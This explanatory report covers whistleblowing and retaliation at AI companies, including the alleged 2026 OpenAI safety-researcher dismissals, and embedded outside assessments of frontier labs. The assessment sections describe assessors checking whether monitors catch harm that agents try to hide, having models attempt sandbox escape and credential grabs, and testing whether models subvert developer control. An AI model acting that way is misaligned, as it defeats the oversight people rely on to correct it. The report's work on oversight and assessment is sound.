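Weighting cases by the size of fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%. The employees' share is probably too low, because a secret tip from an employee could look like a reporter's own discovery.

Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities significantly altered as a result. In 45% of cases exposed by employees, the employee stayed unnamed. Financial rewards made a difference. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where people who reveal fraud against the government are often legally entitled to a reward, and only 14% elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley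 Act's protection for employees had any effect. By contrast, journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely than comparable colleagues to move to a better job.

The study should apply to AI in one important way. Employees learn about fraud through their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it, and a safety evaluator has the same advantage over a reporter.

But these proportions do not apply to AI companies. Every case in the sample surfaced and led to a lawsuit, usually after investors lost money. A dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone does not cause losses or lead to a lawsuit. Journalists can sometimes spot fraud in published accounts, but a model used only by staff may leave no public trace. Reporters covering AI therefore probably depend on insiders more than financial reporters do.

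There is also no settled profession of AI auditors with a legal duty to look for wrongdoing. Such a duty may matter a great deal. Financial auditors exposed 6% of the frauds that came to light before the Enron and WorldCom scandals and 24% afterward, when a new standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud.

### Does public pressure work?

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that public criticism can influence AI companies when there is no time to wait for legislation. Many employees want their company to behave well, and executives worry that disillusioned staff will leave and be hard to replace. He therefore wants staff to object loudly, journalists to investigate, and experts to explain what the companies are doing wrong.

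His best example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. The leaked text would have let only the Commerce Secretary ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and each order would have expired after 45 days. It would also have overridden much of the frontier AI law in California, New York and Illinois. After heavy criticism online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state law. Wiblin considers the promised changes too small, because states still could not halt training or deployment.

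OpenAI retreated over its exit agreements even more quickly in 2024, within days of press reports. By comparison, the federal whistleblower bill was still pending after almost 18 months. So Wiblin is right about speed, at least for some demands. In both of his side's successes, reporters or critics could quote the offending terms from a document, and they asked for a change that required little sacrifice from the company. Coxon, Robinson and the Axios sources wanted something that would have required far more, and it is difficult to find a decision that any of them clearly caused.

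Critics of leaks worry first that a disclosure might hand a rival years of research or show an attacker how to get round a safeguard. That is a serious objection to publishing code or weights, but a weak one in these cases. The 2024 letter expressly accepted the protection of trade secrets. Coxon and Robinson mostly offered opinions, and the Axios story gave no technical detail that would help anyone build or steal a model.

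The complaint about drama is fairer. Coxon's posts contained fewer checkable facts than an ordinary incident report but reached a much larger audience. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. The starkest prediction gets the most attention, and reporting it may also help a journalist's career. Still, drama can bring out better evidence, as when Coxon's resignation led Hubinger and Marks to confirm parts of Coxon's account.

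Whether outsiders can verify a claim depends mainly on how specific it is. Kokotajlo's claim about Bing named a company and a product, so Microsoft had to investigate and eventually correct itself. Anthropic could not deny the wording of its own draft bill. A company can answer the Axios story with a general statement about its commitment to safety, and nobody outside can show that the statement fails to address the story's claims.

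The details that would let others check an insider's warning are often the ones that the insider has promised to keep secret and that could expose their identity. A reporter can ease this problem by examining a test log and publishing only its substance, along with the model, date and conditions of the test. Readers then have to trust the reporter's reading of the log, but the company has a precise claim to answer.

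## Judging a claim of retaliation

Employers rarely admit to firing someone for reporting a danger. They give another reason, often poor performance or a breach of confidentiality, and a court has to decide whether the report played a part. The employee generally has to show four things:

- they made a report that the law protects;
- the employer knew about it;
- the employer then harmed them, for example by dismissing or demoting them;
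- the report helped to cause that harm.

### How the burden of proof shifts

The cause is usually the hardest part to prove, because the evidence about motive is in the employer's files and in managers' heads. Section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code sets out two steps for proving it. The employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in what happened to them, though not necessarily the main one. The employer must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if the employee had never reported anything. The employer's standard is much higher than the employee's and roughly means "highly probable". SB 53 uses the same two steps for the employees it covers.

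Suppose jurors think there is a 60% chance that an engineer's report contributed to her dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have fired her anyway for copying files. She wins, because her employer has to meet a higher standard of proof than she does, and 60% is enough only for hers.

The California Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint manufacturer, said his supervisor had told him to mix the wrong tints into slow-selling paint so the company would not have to buy it back. He complained, and the company later fired him, citing poor performance. A lower court had required Lawson to show that this reason was a pretext. The Supreme Court held that he did not have to, so an employee in California can win even if the employer's stated reason is true.

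Timing also helps in judging a claim. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report that section 1102.5 protects, though the employer can rebut the presumption.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni wanted the company to keep its models' chains of thought readable. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and investigators had relied on this reasoning to reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in. Wang wanted the whole industry to slow down.

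The fullest account of what happened is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks.

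Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked for their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help read the logs of the break-in. Security staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

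| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

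Korbak says that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. In its first public statement, the company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On October 9 it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to The Indian Express (2026), which printed the full statement. OpenAI also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman said that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the firings, and that the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. OpenAI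 did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, let its safety researchers go on talking openly with outsiders, and set clear rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations. A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, which did not include giving the three their jobs back.

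On October 29, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They set a deadline of November 13 and also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings to cut METR off, but on November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Critics say the access is much narrower than the company had promised.

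### Applying the test

Two of the four elements look easy. Dismissal is plainly harm. OpenAI also knew the researchers' views, since Balesni had posted Greenblatt's proposal on monitoring in an internal channel that included the chief scientist, and the company itself praised the three for their "willingness to speak up". (A court would still want to know whether the people who decided on the dismissals knew of any particular report.)

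It is less clear whether they made a protected report. As safety researchers, they would have a good claim to be covered employees under SB 53, and a board member or senior executive could probably receive a protected report. But a proposal that the industry avoid a type of model is closer to policy advice than to a report of a "specific and substantial danger". The researchers could reply that a model whose reasoning nobody can read is more likely to evade control, which is one of the dangers the law covers. The answer depends on what they wrote and said inside OpenAI, most of which is not public.

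Casar's letter, citing the *New York Times*, describes a warning that fits the law better. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They were describing a specific failure in ongoing work.

The researchers' conversations with METR and Greenblatt are a weaker basis for a claim, because California's laws protect reports to superiors and public authorities, and METR and Greenblatt are neither. If OpenAI fired Korbak only for the way he spoke to METR, it may have acted legally even if those conversations were part of his job. His claim would be stronger if he could prove that OpenAI fired him, as he says he believes, for months of internal warnings about monitoring.

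The evidence that the firings were retaliation is mixed. OpenAI fired three prominent advocates of outside scrutiny on the same day, within about two months of Balesni's August proposal, and Korbak says it gave him no written reasons. But the investigation began with a newspaper-style leak that any company would have looked into, and the researchers had deleted messages to the man under suspicion. Many other critics inside OpenAI kept their jobs. By the researchers' own count, 394 employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development.

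Balesni himself raised another possibility. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes his wish that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If so, OpenAI treated the three unfairly but did not retaliate against them. In most US jobs, an employer may fire someone over a sincere mistake.

The public evidence isn't enough to decide among these explanations. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated the other people it questioned. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would struggle to show that it would have fired the three researchers anyway. Records of who made the decision and when would also help, as would the wording of the policies at the time. The deleted chats may be lost to both sides, which could leave neither able to show whether they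 contained secrets.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher on AI reasoning. The first reports did not make clear what the two men had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

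Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview, which the blogger thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, particularly Chinese ones. After a major security incident he sent it to the board, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. He said investigators later questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. By his account, the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it had fired him instead of giving him another warning.

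An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company had told its board about the incident before he joined.

If OpenAI did say what Aschenbrenner remembers, he had better evidence of cause than the three researchers have made public. He would have had difficulty showing that the law protected the memo. SB 53 did not yet exist, and section 1102.5 would have helped him only if he reasonably believed that the weak security broke a law. Covered employees now have a better chance of protection for such a report. But companies may also have learned to say less about their reasons for dismissals. Giving Aschenbrenner an explicit reason made OpenAI look worse, thezvi suggests, and this may have affected how it handled the later dismissals.

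A company that enforced its confidentiality rules impartially might still fire a disproportionate number of safety staff, because they are the people most likely to have something worth sharing and a reason to share it. The two episodes look like a pattern, since both involved safety staff sharing material with outside researchers, but that alone doesn't show retaliation.

### Why contact with assessors is hard to judge

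Korbak's work shows the difficulty. He was OpenAI's technical contact for an investigation that depended on reading models' reasoning, and he had also worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. If an assessor had asked him why a transcript contained so few intermediate steps, a full answer might have explained how far to trust the transcript, which is what an assessor is there to find out, but also revealed how the new model worked, one of OpenAI's most valuable secrets.

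The outsider's role can be just as unclear. Greenblatt was helping METR with the logs, working for another safety organisation and campaigning for companies to keep reasoning readable. Balesni says he had permission to discuss the monitoring proposal with Greenblatt, but permission to discuss one subject does not cover every subject or mean that any app is allowed. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's own Slack and on Signal. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, but an investigator looking for a leak could reasonably see them as a way of hiding evidence.

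Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. That may well be true, but if the agreement was oral, the company can later say that the employee went beyond it, and the employee has no document to show otherwise.

### Rules that would make such cases decidable

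Written authorisation would help most. Before an employee starts working with an assessor, the company should state whom they may talk to, on which subjects, through which channels and until when, and list what they must not share. Anthropic partly did this when it told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", the internal designs of its models. Under that rule, an employee who described an architecture to METR would plainly be in breach, but one who described a failed safety test normally would not. However, assessors may then miss dangers that come from the architecture, such as the one that worried the OpenAI researchers. A named official could approve exceptions in writing.

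Next, employees and assessors should use a channel that keeps a record, and the company and the employee should each have a copy that the other cannot alter. Either could then use the record to show whether a message broke a rule. The company must not use these records to catch whistleblowers. Someone who wants to tell an assessor that managers are hiding test results needs a private route, and the authorisation should allow its use in advance.

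Before dismissing an employee, a company should give them written reasons that state the rule they allegedly broke, the date, the evidence and why a warning would not be enough. The employee should have a few days to answer. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish an accusation, but it doesn't justify keeping the details from the person accused.

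An outside reviewer should then examine any dismissal of a person who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with an assessor. The board's independent directors could appoint a retired judge or an employment lawyer, who would see the confidential evidence and compare the case with how the company treated others for similar conduct. The reviewer could publish a conclusion without revealing the confidential evidence. Companies sometimes must act quickly against leaks and spies, but they can cut off an employee's access the same day and keep paying them until the review ends.

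These measures would make it harder for an employer to invent a pretext afterwards, though a determined one could still find a way. They would also help an employer with a sound case, which currently has to ask the public to take its word.

### The effect on the remaining staff

OpenAI lost three experienced safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. It is harder to establish whether the firings frightened their colleagues. Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with the company, but frightened employees would be unlikely to say so under their own names. OpenAI says that spirited debate continues every day and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

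Wang fears that staff will be too afraid to tell assessors "what's really going on", and the November agreements partly support her worry. Under Apollo Research's terms, assessors contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees. But someone who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over outside contact may not want the company to know that they approached an assessor.

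The dismissals have not silenced everyone, since insiders still spoke anonymously to Axios in November. People who are afraid could even go to reporters instead of assessors, because reporters can promise not to tell the company who they are.

OpenAI could provide some evidence on this by publishing how many employees raised safety concerns or spoke to assessors in the months before and after October 1. A fall would not prove that people were afraid, since the summer's break-ins probably led to an unusually high number of concerns. An anonymous survey by an outside body would be better evidence, especially if it asked staff whether they know what they are allowed to tell METR.

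## Agreeing the terms of an outside assessment

The contract between an outside assessor and the company largely determines what employees may tell the assessor. It also determines which systems the assessors can examine, how long they stay and whether the company can stop them publishing. No US law now in force requires a developer to let assessors in, so a company can refuse any term it dislikes, and assessors have often settled for less than they wanted.

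### Four depths of assessment

Most assessors test a model by sending it tasks over the internet and studying the answers, without seeing the systems around it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

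In a document review, assessors read a company's own account of a risk and look for gaps in the argument, sometimes with access to confidential evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about models that automate research. A reviewer can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, but mostly has to trust that the company's systems work as the documents describe.

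*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, not only their models. Auditors would use deep access to confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would also examine computing hardware and how managers make decisions, because a company can do harm with a model it never releases.

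In an embedded assessment, the assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that these assessors can attack the monitoring system the company actually runs. A remote assessor might get a copy, which could be out of date.

Working inside a company doesn't guarantee a view of the whole company. METR's first assessment under OpenAI's new programme covers a single training run.

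### Measuring access and assurance

An assessor needs access to the model, information about it (such as its training data, safeguards and internal test results) and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the first two to define three access levels:

- AL1 is "black-box" access with minimal information. The assessor can query the model and read its output, sometimes including its reasoning. This might be enough for a minor update.
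- AL2 is "grey-box" access with substantial information. The assessor also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. This might suit a model with significantly greater capabilities.
- AL3 is "white-box" access with comprehensive information. The assessor can study the model's internal activity in full and train it further. This might suit a step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results.

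The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. The paper matches its three levels to the Code's three standards ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes). This matching is the researchers' interpretation and does not bind the EU AI Office.

The time outside assessors get with a model varies from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in models, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short tests with little access are likely to miss dangers, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do and assessors have no time to fix a faulty test and run it again.

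Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What it means | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best practice of early 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
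| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Pilots, once the methods exist |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can also rule out significant deception by the company | Pilots, after AAL-3 |

Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was technically or organisationally feasible in January 2026. Readers of today's assessments, including embedded ones, therefore still have to assume that the company did not try to deceive its assessors.

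### The promises and the contracts

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed his company to embedded assessment whether or not its rivals followed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised a team of outsiders ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that such a team could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access.

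Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on independent evaluation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that the accord did not settle how to fund the evaluators or how much access to give them.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 that six METR employees had started work with access roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that the company is developing. Assessors in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. So far only METR has reached the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

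OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings. The table compares three of the arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
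| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for security, secrecy or technical reasons | Anything OpenAI declines to add to the agreed access |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

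Anthropic's contract with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's agreements do not yet match Altman's pledge, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was central to Amodei's proposal.

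OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Scope and evidence

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, sets out seven choices that companies and assessors must make: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, contract terms, public disclosure and escalation. For scope, Charnock and colleagues list three areas of internal use and recommend that assessors cover at least those three.

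- Monitoring of AI agents: assessors check how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, whether the monitors catch harm that an agent tries to hide, and whether anyone reviews an alert in time.
- Security controls and permissions: assessors can tell a capable model to try to escape its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it works. They also check whether agents can get passwords, data or computing power that their tasks don't require.
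- Alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend: assessors test checkpoints from the middle of training, because a bad tendency can show there and leave no visible trace in the finished model. They also ask researchers whether current methods will still work in three, six and twelve months.

Monitoring is the most practical area to assess first because METR has already piloted such an assessment at Anthropic. Tests of security controls could prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, but they require details that would help an attacker. Alignment work needs the most expertise and involves the most valuable training methods. Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to cover the protection of model weights and compliance with any future agreement to slow development.

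Assessors can gather information from systems, staff and documents. With direct access to systems, they can run their own tests, though a live test may set off false alarms or disrupt other work. Interviews reveal things nobody wrote down, but employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Documents show how the company tested its own safeguards, but lawyers may have to remove personal data from them first.

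The recommendation is to use all three sources and check them against one another. Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refuses a request should tell them exactly why. Under Transluce's contract, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Knowing that refusals will be published gives a company some reason to refuse fewer requests.

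### Duration and timing

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Both sides can plan staff and costs | Time may run out before the assessors can answer their questions |
| Flexible period, until the work meets agreed criteria | Assessors can follow up unexpected findings | Costs are hard to predict, and the two sides may disagree about when to stop |
| Continuous presence | Assessors see changes as they happen and can check that fixes last | It needs the most staff, and assessors may grow close to the company |
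| One-off, when the company agrees | It is easy to arrange and good for trying out a method | The company may invite scrutiny only when it expects a good result |
| Regular intervals | Assessors can compare results over time | The company can prepare for a known date |
| After set events, such as an incident | Scarce assessors go where the risk has changed | Assessors depend on the company to report the event |
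| Unannounced | Assessors see ordinary working conditions | Vetting and supervision are hard to arrange at short notice |

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where that isn't possible yet, they suggest flexible reviews at regular intervals, plus extra reviews after specified events. They regard this as a temporary measure that gives much weaker assurance.

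The argument for a continuous presence is strongest for monitoring and permissions, which a company may change at any time. Management and safety culture change more slowly, so Brundage and colleagues would examine them periodically and in depth. They would use automated checks for whatever changes fastest, and treat each finding as expired once its assumptions no longer hold.

The main obstacle is a shortage of people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Even the narrow investigation of the Hugging Face break-in grew from two days on site to six, and the AI models that helped analyse the records cost about $400,000 to run. Six people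 can still examine a few important systems well, but their report would not be a verdict on the whole company.

### Who pays and who chooses

The fifth choice is the contract terms, which cover access rights, the handling of secrets, independence and legal protection. Independence is the most contentious because an assessor that needs a company's money or goodwill has a reason to soften its findings. Charnock and colleagues would bar significant commercial ties and any payment that depends on the result.

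Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and a workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such ties. Goodfire's work is also doubtful as independent assessment because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

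Nonprofits that refuse payment from developers protect their independence but have to rely on donors, just as demand for their work is growing. Brundage and colleagues call for new payment models but don't settle on one. If all developers paid into a common fund, an assessor's income would no longer depend on pleasing any one of them, although somebody independent would have to distribute the money.

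Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their assessors, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. Screening people for security risks and conflicts of interest is reasonable, and even the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent to each inspector. But a company could use the same power to exclude its sharpest critics, so it should have to explain each refusal to someone outside management. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

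### Resident inspectors in nuclear power and banking

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, permanently stations examiners at those with more than $500 billion in assets. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to this kind of bank supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

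Outside assessors at AI companies resemble nuclear inspectors and bank examiners more in their daily work than in their power over the firm. Inspectors and examiners work for the government, so the firm doesn't choose them or negotiate their access, and it can't dismiss them after a bad report. Krell adds that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures tested over decades.

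Even government inspectors can grow too close to the firms they watch. After sharing an office with a company's staff for years, they may start to excuse its habits or hope for a job there. Regulators respond by rotating inspectors and restricting which jobs they can take next. In the US, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, and a similar rule covers senior auditors who want top financial posts at a client.

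These rules are harder to apply to AI. Few people have the necessary skills, each new assessor needs time to learn a company's systems, and a ban on anyone with past ties to a developer would exclude many of the best candidates. Charnock and colleagues therefore put most weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. They also suggest that colleagues who don't work inside the company should regularly review the embedded team's findings, which even a small nonprofit could arrange.

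### Who can stop publication

An assessor might publish nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary or a detailed report. Publishing nothing protects secrets best and may attract reluctant companies, but outsiders learn nothing. A bare statement may mislead them, since they could take the company's participation as a sign that its practices are sound. A summary gives the conclusions without enough evidence to judge them. A detailed report provides that evidence but takes longer to prepare and could expose weaknesses to attackers.

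Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. These would explain the scope, findings, evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company could correct factual errors and remove narrow categories of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The assessor would control the text and say whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. The company would then publish its response, with a timetable for the changes it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others.

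Another possibility is an exit clause, which lets a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learns that the assessment took place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but companies would use it to block the reports the public most needs.

Outside assessors have gained more freedom to discuss companies' redactions since the summer. In a pilot at OpenAI that ended on August 11, METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Newer contracts allow METR to publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, and allow Apollo Research and Transluce to explain how OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions.

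OpenAI's terms still include two important restrictions on what outside assessors can publish. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which the public has no other way to examine, though the board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full report. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule on employee information guards against rumour, but a company could also use it to suppress an employee's account that no document supports. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

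### When a company ignores a finding

Without an agreed procedure for escalation, assessors can only report a problem and hope that somebody acts. They could report to a named senior employee, who can take responsibility quickly but may want to play down bad news. A board has more authority, if it is independent enough to use it. A government agency may be able to compel a response, though companies could be less willing to volunteer for an assessment if problems might be reported to the government.

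Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, then taking serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body. For now, they treat reporting to government as a high-priority extension for cases when the company's own oversight has failed. Transluce's contract includes much of this, since its staff can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI executives and, if necessary, directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

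Assessors also need protection if they speak out, because most US whistleblower laws do not clearly cover them. The contract can include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that it preserve whistleblowing rights, make exceptions to confidentiality for reports to the authorities, and forbid retaliation by the developer or the assessor's own employer. Even then, a company could decline to renew the contract, which is another reason for a legal duty to host assessors.

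### What developers worry about

The most serious concern is that an assessor inside the company may overhear conversations, learn how its engineers solve problems, and take those secrets to a rival. Companies can respond with company-owned laptops, escorts, activity logs and checks on what leaves the building. In patent lawsuits, experts already read an opponent's source code on secured computers and take no copies away. Assessors could also agree to wait before joining a competitor, a restriction that many of the company's own employees don't face. On-site work may even be safer than remote testing, which often requires companies to expose login credentials over the internet.

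These measures work well for code and documents but less well for ideas, because assessors cannot be made to forget what they learn. The surest way to protect ideas is to keep some subjects off limits, as Anthropic does with model architecture.

Companies also fear legal exposure, because an assessor's notes may become evidence in a lawsuit. In a similar case, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The contract can require assessors to tell the company about such demands where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to reveal problems. A company that refuses all assessment avoids the risk entirely, which is unfair to those that agree to it. Requiring every developer to undergo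 assessment would remove that advantage.

The objection about staff time is easier to answer. Assessors need vetting, equipment and supervision, but so do new employees. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the work, and a company could reuse some of the results in the summaries of internal-use risk that California requires. The burden is probably heavier for the assessors, because an expert who spends months inside one company isn't testing other companies' models.

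### What the law requires

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but the evaluators can work through an interface. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed US legislation that would require evaluators inside frontier laboratories, but Congress has not enacted it.

Illinois has gone further than any other US state. From 2028, SB 315 will require each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance". The auditors will check whether the developer has complied with the part of the law that requires a published safety framework. They could therefore catch a company that breaks its own rules but might pass one whose rules are weak. Because each developer will hire its own auditor, it will have the same influence over selection and payment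 that critics object to in the voluntary contracts. Congress could remove the audit requirement before the first audit by overriding state laws on frontier AI.

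## What outside assessors have seen and published

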